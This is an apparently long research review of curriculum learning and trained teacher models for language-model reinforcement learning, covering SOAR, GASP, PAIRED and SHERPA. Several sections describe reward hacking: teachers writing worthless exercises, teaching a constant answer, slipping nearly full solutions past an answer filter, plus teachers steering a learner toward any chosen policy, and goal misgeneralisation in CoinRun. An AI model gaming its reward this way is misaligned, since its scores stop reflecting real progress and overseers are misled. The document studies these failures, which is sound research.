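The table gives success rates in percent. In each pair, the first figure is for the hard level and the second is for the level kept out of training.

| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
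| Hard level only | 0.0 / 0.0 | 18.1 / 6.5 | 38.2 / 20.6 |
| Even mixture | 26.3 / 5.3 | 18.1 / 9.2 | 46.3 / 25.7 |
| Strict order | 5.8 / 0.7 | 31.5 / 12.6 | 46.7 / 25.6 |
| Bell curve, fast | 32.9 / 7.3 | 18.9 / 7.3 | 47.9 / 26.5 |
| Bell curve, medium | 10.5 / 0.7 | 41.0 / 19.2 | 48.7 / 27.6 |
| Bell curve, slow | 2.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 10.2 | 46.7 / 26.3 |
| Cosine | 0.0 / 0.0 | 15.8 / 6.4 | 47.6 / 28.6 |

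The easier tasks clearly helped on Blocksworld. A student trained only on hard problems solved none of them, and it still solved none when medium and easy problems were added. It solved some only when the mixture also included trivial problems. On MATH, the untrained model solved 8.2% of the test problems at the hardest level. A student trained directly on that level solved 3.7%, while one trained on the even mixture, which excluded that level, solved 25.7%.

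The evidence that order helps is weaker. Strict order did better than the mixture on Countdown, much worse on Blocksworld and about the same on MATH. The bell curve's main results use the best of its three settings for each task, and average 18.0% over the three levels kept out of training, compared with 13.4% for the mixture. With any single setting for all three tasks, the average is between 12.2% and 15.8%. A teacher that can't try several schedules on the final test should expect results closer to that range.

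Chance may also explain some differences. Parashar and colleagues report that the even mixture scored 26.3% on hard Blocksworld problems in one comparison and 21.1% in another. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, strict order scored 0% on these problems and the mixture scored 38.9%. On hard MATH problems, the Llama model scored higher with strict order (28.0%) than with the mixture (22.0%).

### When easy problems get in the way

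Mixing in easy problems lowered the final score on hard ones in an experiment by Qu and colleagues. They combined 256 hard problems from their tests of POPE with 256 easy ones that the untrained model solved about 30% of the time. The model trained on this mix improved faster on the hard problems at first than one trained on them alone, but it levelled off at a lower score. Replacing the easy problems with ones that the untrained model solved about 60% of the time left even more of the hard problems unsolved.

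After training on a mixture of the hard problems and 1,000 easy ones, pass@1 on the hard set was 2.2%, compared with 13.6% after training on the hard problems alone. Some of this drop may be because the model trained less on hard problems. If training samples all the problems evenly, only about a fifth of the rollouts in this mixture go to hard ones.

Qu and colleagues attribute the result mainly to ray interference, in which training favours problems that already bring rewards and holds back progress on the rest. For example, suppose the chance p of solving a problem depends on one adjustable number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of p is p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.3 but only 0.001 when p is 0.001, so the easier problem has about 210 times as much influence on the update. If 1% of the easier problem's gradient works against the hard problem, that 0.0021 outweighs the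 hard problem's own gradient of 0.001.

Interference requires the problems to share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In this calculation, it also fades as the easy problem's pass rate approaches 100%, because p × (1 − p) becomes small again. Interference would therefore delay learning on the hard problem rather than prevent it, so it doesn't fully explain why the mixed students levelled off.

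Qu and colleagues tested the explanation with just one hard problem and one easy problem, which was either closely similar in wording to the hard one or unrelated to it. The unrelated problem slowed learning on the hard one substantially. The related problem did much less harm, though they describe it as a slight help in one place and a hindrance in another. The two easy problems had similar success rates, so the difference suggests that what the easy and hard problems have in common matters.

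This may explain why easier tasks helped so much on Blocksworld. Short and long plans use the same moves, so a student that learns to stack one block has learned part of the harder task. Competition problems, by contrast, may have little to do with one another. The tasks in Bu and colleagues' proof are even more closely related than those in Blocksworld, because each stage is part of the target task.

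Adding 256 easy problems lowered the performance of Qu and colleagues' student on the hard training problems but raised its score on the HMMT mathematics competition, a difficult test of new problems. With 1,000 easy problems in the training mixture, adding partial solutions to the hard ones raised the HMMT score from 37.0% to 40.5% and restored pass@1 on the hard set to 14.0%.

### Mixing is a different test from sequencing

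When easy and hard problems are mixed, the easy ones keep competing for updates until the end of training. A staged curriculum can drop the easy problems once the student has learned them. This removes the interference but makes forgetting more likely. Qu and colleagues did not test training on easy problems first and hard ones afterwards. Their result is evidence against mixing unrelated easy problems into a hard training set, but it does not show whether a staged curriculum would have helped.

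The late switch to very hard problems in GLM-4.5's training and the ordered tasks in the Minecraft maze suggest that a curriculum can help on harder tasks. But neither experiment compares training on a mixture with training in sequence on the kind of mathematics problems that Qu and colleagues used.

A fixed order may also add little when the task mixture covers the difficulty range without large gaps, because the student then tends to progress from easy to hard tasks by itself.

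*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* comes close to testing whether a curriculum helps on harder tasks. It compared five schedules, including easy to hard and hard to easy, with the same number of updates. The students learned arithmetic problems with one to five steps, sums with up to ten given quantities, and puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. All the final tests included longer problems than those in training.

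The table shows accuracy in percent on the longest arithmetic problems, which had at least 11 steps or at least 16 quantities:

| Model and test | Untrained | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, steps | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3B, steps | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen 0.6B, steps | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen 1.7B, steps | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Llama 1B, quantities | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Llama 3B, quantities | 10 | 87 | 85 |
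| Qwen 0.6B, quantities | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Training on easy problems helped on much harder ones, but the order of the problems made almost no difference. This was true even where rewards were rare at first. Before training, the smaller Llama model solved 59% of problems with up to six quantities but only 4% of those with ten. After training in random order, it solved 94% of the problems with ten.

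The null result is strong evidence about final scores on these tasks. The study did not measure how quickly the students learned, so they might still reach a given score sooner with an easy-to-hard order. The study also tested only fixed schedules, and a teacher that responds to the student could do better.

### Order outside reinforcement learning

Supervised training gives similarly mixed results. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes a language model trained to design neural networks. A random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at most steps. The one clear exception was a step where the curriculum scored 0.322 and the random order 0.258. The random order was less stable, and at one point all 15 of the model's designs failed. The researchers tried only one random order, so another might have been more stable.

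Some studies of pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, do find an effect. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), models trained on some curricula performed best before they reached the hardest text, which could have been due to the order of the text or to leaving the hardest text out. To separate the two, the researchers shuffled only the text used up to the best point and trained again. This worked better than random training on all the text but worse than training on the same text in curriculum order. Selection and order therefore both contributed, at least in the three settings tested, which the researchers had chosen because those curricula did well early.

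*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports gains and losses on different parts of grammar, which a single overall score could hide. One ordering of the training data raised accuracy on a type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, though the largest model, with 410 million parameters, did not benefit. Ordering by word frequency lowered accuracy on expressions such as "at most" by about 14 points.

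### Reaching problems the model could not solve

A higher pass@1 may only mean that the student more reliably produces solutions it could already find in many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* therefore focuses on pass@256. If a problem is unsolved after 256 attempts, its solution is probably very rare under the student's current policy.

The researchers trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for three rounds. In each round, they measured how hard the training problems were for the current model, had it imitate 20 to 43 solutions from a teacher, and then trained it with GRPO on problems in a chosen difficulty range. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and a set of 500 MATH problems, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

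Across the five models, the total number of problems unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of those 538 but failed 38 that the original models had solved. These counts don't entirely agree with the reported percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number unsolved fell from 53 to 42 when calculated from the percentages, but from 86 to 38 when counted directly.

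The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of problem order because the researchers did not separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the changing difficulty range. Some curricula also did not go from easy to hard. One model began with only the hardest problems and finished with the full range, and another used the same range in all three rounds.

Measuring the difficulty of the 1,948 training problems also took a lot of compute, with up to 1.5 million attempts per round. A strong-transfer comparison would give the ordinary student a corresponding amount of extra training.

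The test itself could also explain the gains. A DeepSeek model made for long reasoning solved only 15.2% of the MATH problems on its first attempt, while an older Qwen model without that specialization solved 49.8%, possibly because the test cut off the DeepSeek model's longer answers. Qu and colleagues warn that length limits can make easy problems look hard, and a model that learned to finish sooner would then appear to have improved at mathematics.

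### From easy training to hard tests

Curriculum designers hope that practice on easy tasks also improves performance on harder ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this across the whole range of difficulty. They used results from thousands of language models to rate the questions in six collections. In their method, borrowed from educational testing, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

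1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if the difficulty is one unit lower. Fitting the formula to all the results gives the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties. Kordi and colleagues then divided each collection into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

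Improvements were usually largest on groups of questions close in difficulty to the training group, and shrank as the gap grew. With a large gap, the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not give consistent gains across the whole range of difficulty.

A curriculum can still work despite this, because it trains the student at every level and so only needs strong transfer between neighbouring levels. That is also why small steps needed so much less training in the corridor.

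The results are worse for curricula that rely on human judgements of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for language models at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH. School grade also predicted difficulty poorly. An order that looks easy-to-hard to a person may therefore be close to random for the student. This mismatch can't explain the null result in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, because accuracy there generally fell as the problems became longer.

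Kordi and colleagues used supervised training, which may have limited transfer. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained only on easy versions of a task generally improved on hard ones too, except with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. GRPO gave the best results. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* likewise reports that supervised training sometimes lowered accuracy on harder problems, while reinforcement learning generally raised it if the model had some initial ability.

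### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

Most of the direct comparisons use fairly small models and tasks with answers that a program can check:

| Study | Type of training | Parameters | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | Mathematics and puzzles |
| Parashar and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.5 to 3 billion in the main tests | Mathematics and puzzles |
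| Qu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 4 billion | Competition mathematics |
| *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* | Reinforcement learning with some imitation | 7 to 8 billion | Competition mathematics |
| *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* | Both, separately | 0.6 to 9 billion | Artificial arithmetic and logic problems |
| Kordi and colleagues | Supervised | 1 to 14 billion | Mathematics, science and general reasoning |
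| *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* | Pretraining | 14 to 410 million | Grammar |

None of these experiments tests a curriculum for long tasks in which a model uses software or other tools over many steps. Rewards on such tasks can be very sparse, so a curriculum could help a lot, but it is harder to find easier tasks that contain a useful part of the target task. Larger models might need less help because they start with higher pass rates, or they might run into the same difficulty on harder problems. Comparisons at one model size can't show which effect is stronger.

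## Training a model to be the teacher

Most of the teachers described so far follow fixed rules, but a teacher can also be trained with reinforcement learning. Its actions are the tasks or hints it gives, and its reward depends on how the student performs. Narvekar and Stone trained a teacher this way to choose among existing tasks, and HiLL's hinter learns to write hints. A language model can also write new tasks, which is useful when no easier ones are available.

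The hard part is choosing the teacher's reward. The aim is to improve the student's performance on the target task, but measuring that improvement requires training a student on each set of tasks the teacher proposes. Many researchers therefore use a measure that takes less compute, such as how often the student succeeds on the teacher's tasks. The teacher can then learn to score well on that measure without teaching the student anything.

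### Three rewards and how to exploit them

Suppose the target is a set of 64 hard mathematics problems. The student can't solve any of them, and five happen to have the answer 2. The teacher writes exercises with answer keys that nobody checks. Let p be the student's pass rate on an exercise. A teacher that earns 1 − p does best when the student always fails, and one that earns 4p(1 − p) does best when the student succeeds half the time. A third option is to pay the teacher for the student's gain in accuracy on the 64 hard problems after practising the exercise. With invented pass rates and gains, four exercises might earn the following:

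| Exercise | p | Reward for failure | Reward for succeeding half the time | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 7 + 5?", with 13 as the key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess the result of a new coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Any question, with 2 as the key | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.078 |
| A useful easier problem | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.031 |

Each reward function gives a higher reward to a worthless exercise than to the useful one. The improvement reward fails because the student learns to answer 2 to everything, which is right for five of the 64 problems. It is still the hardest reward to exploit, since the teacher has to change the student's results on the target problems. Testing the student on hard problems with different answers would also expose this failure.

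A teacher rewarded for gains in the student's score but not penalized for declines could collect extra reward by letting the student forget a skill and relearn it, much as the simulated bicycle rider collected reward by circling. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) trained a teacher that loses a point for every step until the student reaches a set score, and also receives the change in the student's score at each step. This second term is potential-based shaping, with the student's score as the potential, so the teacher gains nothing when the student forgets a skill and relearns it.

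### Alice and Bob

An early way to rule out impossible tasks was to make the teacher perform each task first. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, used two copies of an agent, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. Bob must either undo what she did or, if the environment can be reset, repeat it. Their rewards are

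Bob's reward = −c × t_B

Alice's reward = c × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and c is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps left within the time limit when Alice stopped. With a limit of 30 steps and c = 1, Alice earns 27 − 3 = 24 for a three-step task that Bob fails and 20 − 10 = 10 for a ten-step one. Her reward is therefore highest for the shortest task that Bob can't yet do.

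In a corridor of 25 positions, Bob learned much more slowly when Alice moved at random, because he never got to practise long trips. In the strategy game StarCraft, practice with Alice helped Bob learn to produce soldiers sooner, and he eventually produced more than a student given a bonus for exploring. The StarCraft comparison counts Bob's rollouts on the target task but not his games with Alice, so it shows transfer only in the weak sense.

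Alice's reward also has no connection to the target task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the method in a maze where Bob had to switch on a light, open a door and reach a flag. When the light was initially off in only 30% of the games with Alice, undoing her actions helped Bob learn the target task, because he often had to switch the light back on. Repeating her actions did little to help him. Alice also can't set a task that she is unable to perform.

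### PAIRED and regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a program to build mazes by placing the walls, the start and the goal. When they rewarded it for the student's failures, it had an incentive to make the goal unreachable. Their solution, PAIRED, adds a second student, the antagonist, which works with the maze builder. The original student is the protagonist. The maze builder's reward is the regret:

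regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

Here U is the total discounted reward that a student earns in the maze. The antagonist also receives the regret as its reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. In an impossible maze, both students earn 0, so the builder receives 0 − 0 = 0. Suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes, while the antagonist earns 0.9 in the short one and 0.6 in the long one, where it needs more steps. The builder then receives 0.9 for the short maze and 0.6 for the long one. Once the protagonist can solve the short maze, the builder has to find a harder one.

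Dennis and colleagues tested the students in mazes that people had designed to be difficult. In one maze, students trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for students whose maze builder was rewarded for their failures and 0% for students trained in random mazes. In another, the PAIRED students reached the goal in 18% of attempts, compared with 0% for both other groups.

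Regret is hard to measure exactly, so PAIRED estimates it by subtracting the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best. Luck can inflate this estimate. If a coin toss decides whether a student gets a reward of 1 or 0, and each student makes four attempts, the antagonist's best reward is about 0.94 on average, while the protagonist's average is 0.5. The builder then receives about 0.44 on average, although neither student has anything to learn.

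The antagonist has to be able to solve the mazes, but the maze builder doesn't. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both students, the regret is 0, so the builder gets no reward for making it.

### Paying for difficulty

Language models that write questions for other models often receive a reward based on the student's pass rate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. If the student gets k of n attempts right, the question writer earns

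(n − k)/(n − 1)

or nothing if the student gets all or none of them right. With five attempts, one success earns 1 and four successes earn 0.25. The rule excludes questions that the student never answers correctly, but a single lucky guess earns the full reward.

π-Play reduces this risk by having the question writer look up facts with the search engine, so that the answer key is more likely to be right. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, a student with 8 billion parameters averaged 40.0%, compared with 34.7% for a model trained on labelled questions. The student also received word-by-word guidance from a model that could see how the question writer had built each question, so the difficulty reward explains only part of the result.

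### SOAR's two training loops

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can write useful exercises for problems it can't solve. Its method, SOAR, rewards a teacher model for a student model's improvement on those problems. Both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters.

Sundaram and colleagues collected target problems that this model had failed in all 128 attempts, drawing on three collections of competition-style mathematics (MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench). They split each set evenly between training and testing. The MATH set had 359 training problems and 360 test problems.

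Each round of SOAR has five steps:

1. The teacher writes 256 exercises with answers and divides them into four sets of 64. Its prompt is the same every time and doesn't include the hard problems.
2. In the inner loop, four copies of the student train separately on each set for ten reinforcement learning steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 hard problems drawn from the training half. The reward for a set is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the accuracy of the student before practice.
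4. In the outer loop, the teacher learns to write exercises like those in the sets with above-average rewards. All 64 exercises in a set get the same reward.
5. If the average reward over the last three rounds is above 0.01, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new student, and SOAR keeps that set. Otherwise, the student returns to where it was before the round.

Sundaram and colleagues call the replacement in step 5 a promotion. Afterwards, the teacher has to improve a stronger student, so exercises that worked before may earn it less reward. No run had more than four promotions.

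The threshold of 0.01 equals 0.64 of a problem out of 64. A single student could easily gain that much by luck, but the average covers 16 students in each of three rounds. All the students in a round share the same 64 problems, though, so their results are not fully independent.

### What the exercises achieved

To test the exercises, Sundaram and colleagues trained new students on the sets that SOAR had kept, together with the hard training problems. The table shows the percentage of hard test problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts:

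| Additional exercises | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no training at all | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| None | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| From a teacher paid for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| From SOAR | 18.9 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| All 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

On MATH, SOAR's exercises raised the number of problems the student could sometimes solve from about 35 to about 68 out of 360. The student was still far from solving them reliably, since its accuracy on a single attempt was only 1.7%, compared with 0.5% without the exercises.

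The OlympiadBench result is the best evidence that the teacher didn't learn a trick that works only on its target problems, because SOAR never used OlympiadBench problems to reward the teacher. The exercises behind that result came from the teacher trained on HARP. Students trained on exercises from the MATH teacher scored 10.6% on OlympiadBench.

Human-written problems generally worked as well as SOAR's exercises or better. On MATH, 128 problems picked at random worked better, but the model may have seen some of them before, since it solved 60% of the official MATH training problems and only 37% of the official test problems before any of this training. SOAR is therefore most useful when nobody has suitable easier problems. It still needs correct answers to the hard problems, because the teacher's reward depends on them.

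The trained teacher learned to write useful exercises without becoming better than the original model at solving the hard MATH problems. The original model already had some of this ability, since some students did about as well with its exercises, though the results varied more. Training mainly made the teacher write good exercises more reliably.

This is fairly strong evidence that a model can help a student with problems the model can't solve itself, although "can't solve" overstates the difficulty of some of these problems. As in the POPE experiments, the untrained model occasionally solved them, in 0.3% of new attempts on the MATH test set.

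### A teacher paid for difficulty

For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained other teachers with the same procedure but a different reward. The student attempted each exercise 32 times, and the teacher's reward was 1 − p, where p is the fraction of attempts that succeeded, or zero if every attempt failed. The reward was highest, at 31/32, when the student solved an exercise exactly once, so these teachers had an incentive to write very hard exercises rather than ones the student would solve half the time.

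During training, the teachers rewarded for difficulty earned steadily higher rewards while their exercises became more alike. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. For 128 exercises, the untrained model scored 34.9, the SOAR teachers 32.0 and 34.7, and the teachers rewarded for difficulty 10.8.

One of the three teachers rewarded for difficulty produced exercises that helped students little or not at all on any of the three collections, while some of the others worked very well. The 14.1% average on MATH therefore combines very different results, and the one bad teacher accounts for part of SOAR's lead. The experiment shows that this difficulty reward is unreliable, but it didn't test a reward that peaks when the student succeeds half the time.

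### Good questions with wrong answers

Many of SOAR's exercises had wrong answers. Sundaram and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether each question was well posed, meaning complete and solvable, and whether its answer was correct:

| Source of the exercises | Well posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Teacher paid for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% |
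| Trained SOAR teacher | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| Sets that SOAR kept | 64.6% | 32.8% |

They conclude that well-posed questions matter more than correct answers. In the table, the teachers rewarded for difficulty had the highest share of correct answers, but their students did worse than SOAR's, so a high share of correct answers clearly isn't enough. The evidence for well-posed questions is weaker, because their share in the sets that SOAR kept was only 1.1 percentage points higher than in the exercises from the teachers rewarded for difficulty. Variety may explain more of the difference between the students. A direct test would be to correct the answers in SOAR's exercises, leave the questions unchanged and train new students on them.

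Wrong answers in the teacher's key may do little harm because the student rarely gives the same wrong answer. If the key for 7 + 5 is 13 and every attempt gives 12, all the attempts get the same reward and the student learns nothing. But the teacher and student start as the same model, so they may sometimes make the same mistake, and training would then reinforce it.

The student can also learn something from an exercise with a wrong answer key. It gets 120 points for a correct answer and 10 or 20 for a wrong one in the required format, so the exercise can still teach it to finish its answers properly. This can't explain all of SOAR's benefit, because students trained only on the hard problems got the same points for format.

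### The cost of training students over and over

Each round of SOAR trains 16 students. If each step uses eight exercises with 32 attempts at each, ten steps take 2,560 rollouts per student, or 40,960 per round. Over 200 rounds, that is about 8.2 million rollouts, not counting tests on the hard problems or the five extra steps per student that SOAR adds after a promotion.

A full run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or 1,536 to 1,920 GPU-hours. Training one new student used eight GPUs for about 12 hours, or 96 GPU-hours. The search for exercises used 16 to 20 times as much compute as training a student, and it produced between 128 and 256 exercises.

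Sundaram and colleagues tested whether a student could match SOAR by making more attempts at the hard MATH problems during training. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 32 to 128 increased the share of problems solved in 32 tries from 9.6% to 12.4%, still well below SOAR's 18.9%. However, SOAR used much more compute than this student did. More training might not have closed the gap, since students that trained only on hard problems got worse late in training.

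A developer could make the exercises once and reuse them to train many students. But Sundaram and colleagues tested them only on new copies of the same model, and a different model may need different exercises.

### Guided self-play for programming

*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the inner loop by showing the teacher a hard problem and asking for an easier version. The same 7-billion-parameter programming model acts as both teacher and student. The targets are 146 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. The model had failed each one in all 100 attempts, both before training and at every checkpoint of several training runs.

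The teacher first writes an easier variant of a hard problem, which Jana and colleagues call a lemma. GASP accepts the lemma if the student's pass rate p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The teacher then writes a harder variant of the lemma, called a lift, without seeing the original problem. GASP accepts the lift if p is between 0.1 and 0.5. Within these ranges, the teacher's rewards are

lemma: [4p(1 − p)]^5

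lift: 10p × [(1 − p)/0.9]^9

The lemma reward is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.42 at p = 0.3. The lift reward is highest at p = 0.1 and falls to 0.03 at p = 0.5. The teacher loses 0.5 points for a problem outside the accepted range. GASP also rejects problems that are too similar to earlier ones. Without this check, some runs lost much of their variety.

A computer can run the teacher's programs to get the correct outputs, so wrong answer keys are much less of a problem than in SOAR. GASP also rejects programs that give different outputs when run again, which rules out the coin toss. But the teacher could still exploit the reward. Students often have to work out a program from a few example inputs and outputs, and if two rules fit the examples equally well, they have to guess.

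In three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 hard problems at least once. Several comparison models solved none, but this was guaranteed because Jana and colleagues had used the same models to select problems that none of them solved. Comparing versions of GASP is fairer. When the teacher wrote only hard variants, without an easier step first, students solved two of the problems. This suggests the easier step helped, although a problem solved at one checkpoint was often unsolved at the next.

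On 216 newer programming problems, GASP solved 33.7% in at least one of 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for self-play without target problems and 33.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning on real problems. Combining GASP with real problems raised the figure to 34.5%. GASP alone led ordinary training by about one problem. Jana and colleagues used the same 216 problems to choose the best checkpoint of each run.

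GASP provides some evidence that a model can simplify a problem that it can't solve, but Jana and colleagues didn't check whether the variants led towards the original. In one hard problem, a person walks around a grid and can't move once a magnet is in a neighbouring cell. The lemma was to find the largest connected open area in a maze, which is a sensible first step. The lift then allowed diagonal connections. This made the problem harder but no closer to the original, which is hard because of the rule about magnets.

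### A teacher that holds a conversation

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SHERPA*, trained a teacher to tutor a student through a conversation. The teacher, a model with 8 billion parameters, first solves a mathematics problem in private. It then has up to ten turns to help a student with 1.7 billion parameters. Its reward is

student's accuracy after tutoring − student's accuracy without tutoring

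The student attempts the same problem eight times under each condition, with the whole conversation in its context during the second test. Its parameters never change. The reward therefore measures how useful the conversation is as a hint, not what the student can do once the conversation is removed.

The simplest way for the teacher to exploit this reward would be to tell the student the answer, so a separate model checks every message and blocks any that contain the answer or a sum that equals it. Worked steps are allowed, so the teacher can still reveal almost the whole solution. If the answer is 25, it can work through the problem as far as 2x = 50 and leave the student to divide by two.

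Xu and colleagues also wanted the teacher to adapt to different students. They created seven types of student. Six each accept only one style of help, such as an explanation of why a step is valid or a comparison of two approaches, and the seventh accepts any style. If a message has the wrong style, the student doesn't see it, and the teacher receives a complaint instead. The teacher trained with four of the seven types.

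Without tutoring, the students solved 36% of the test problems. With an untrained teacher they solved 48.6%, and with the trained teacher 69.0%, on average across all seven types. A teacher trained only with students that accept any style reached 52.0%, so most of the gain depended on training with varied students. The trained teacher also helped students based on two other models, though less.

Part of the improvement came from matching each student's preferred style more often, which raised the share of messages that reached the student from 44.6% to 57.4%. The larger change was that the first message to get through raised accuracy by 24.7 percentage points after training, compared with 4.1 before. The teacher may have learned to explain better or to fit more of the solution into one message, and its reward is the same in both cases. HiLL's penalty for hint reliance is one way to discourage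 the teacher from giving away too much. Another would be to delete the conversation and then test the student on a new problem.

Human judgements give some evidence that the explanations improved. In a study, 96 high-school teachers compared the teaching quality of single replies from the trained and untrained models in existing conversations. They favoured the trained model's reply in 728 judgements and the untrained model's in 187, with 45 ties. The study did not measure whether anyone learned from the replies.

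Adding rules about good teaching to the reward didn't help. When Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.25 points for each blocked message, the students' accuracy was almost unchanged at 69.1%. With a penalty of 0.5, it fell to 57.5%.

Sherpa can't show whether a model can tutor a student on problems that the model itself can't solve, because Xu and colleagues removed those problems. Preparing a solution helped the untrained teacher, whose students solved 48.6% of the problems with this step and 45.3% without it. Gemini 3.8 Flash was better at mathematics than the trained teacher, but it raised the students' accuracy to 70.1%, only 1.1 points higher than the trained teacher did.

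## Checking what the teacher's choices have taught

A student can finish a curriculum with high scores and still have learned something nobody intended. The teacher may earn reward without teaching what was intended, or the student may come to depend on the teacher's intervention or solve problems only when given a hint. Testing the student on the target task without help usually exposes these failures. A student that does well on the target task for the wrong reason is harder to detect.

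### How much the teacher controls

Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, calculated how quickly a teacher can use rewards to give a student any policy it chooses. Their student is a Q-learner. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for each action a in each state s, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it updates one entry:

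new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets the size of the update. The teacher sees the table, knows this rule, sets the reward r and decides when training ends. It only needs the intended action to have the highest final estimate in every state, even if the estimates are inaccurate or the policy it teaches is bad for the task.

Take the grid of two rows and three columns again, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. A student that has learned the task is in the bottom right-hand cell, just below the goal. Its estimate is 1 for moving up and 0.81 for moving left. The teacher makes it move left once and pays it 0.4, so the new estimate for moving left is

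0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 1.01

The student now estimates a higher value for moving left than for entering the goal. If training ends here, it may go back and forth between two cells forever. One more move left with the true reward of 0 would lower the estimate for that move to 0.91, and the student would enter the goal again. The final policy therefore depends on one reward and on when the teacher stops.

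The number of steps a teacher needs depends on what else it controls. In the table, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, H is the length of a rollout, and ε is the probability that the student takes a random action. D is the number of moves to the farthest state, and p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The last two rows leave out constant factors.

| What the teacher controls | Expected steps in the worst case |
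|---|---|
| Rewards, states and the student's actions | S |
| Rewards and states | S × (A − 1) |
| Rewards, and which of the possible next states occurs | S × A × H × [1/(1 − ε)]^D |
| Rewards only | S × A × H × [1/((1 − ε) × p_min)]^D |

With five cells outside the goal and four actions, the first two rows give 5 and 15 steps. The weaker teachers need more steps because they must lead the student to a state before teaching it anything there. If D is 20 and ε is 0.1, the last factor in the third row is 8.2. If p_min is also 0.5, the last factor in the fourth row is 8.6 million. A student that never explores at random is the easiest to teach, whether the lesson is good or bad.

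A teacher that controls only rewards is doing reward shaping, but without the restriction to potential-based bonuses that protects the best policy.

The theory assumes that the teacher can give rewards of any size, and Zhang and colleagues leave the case of bounded rewards for later work. It also assumes that each update changes one entry in a table. In a neural network, one update changes the student's behaviour in many states at once, so a teacher can't set the policy state by state. The student generalises from the tasks it has seen, and the teacher's choice of tasks may allow it to generalise in several ways.

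### Tasks that fit two goals

A student can learn the wrong goal even if every reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a student on CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the student generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

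In goal misgeneralisation, the student keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its trainers intended. This differs from a loss of skill, where the student gets stuck or dies.

It can be hard to identify which wrong goal a student has learned. To test whether the CoinRun student was heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made that wall passable. The student went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

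In another experiment, the student learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

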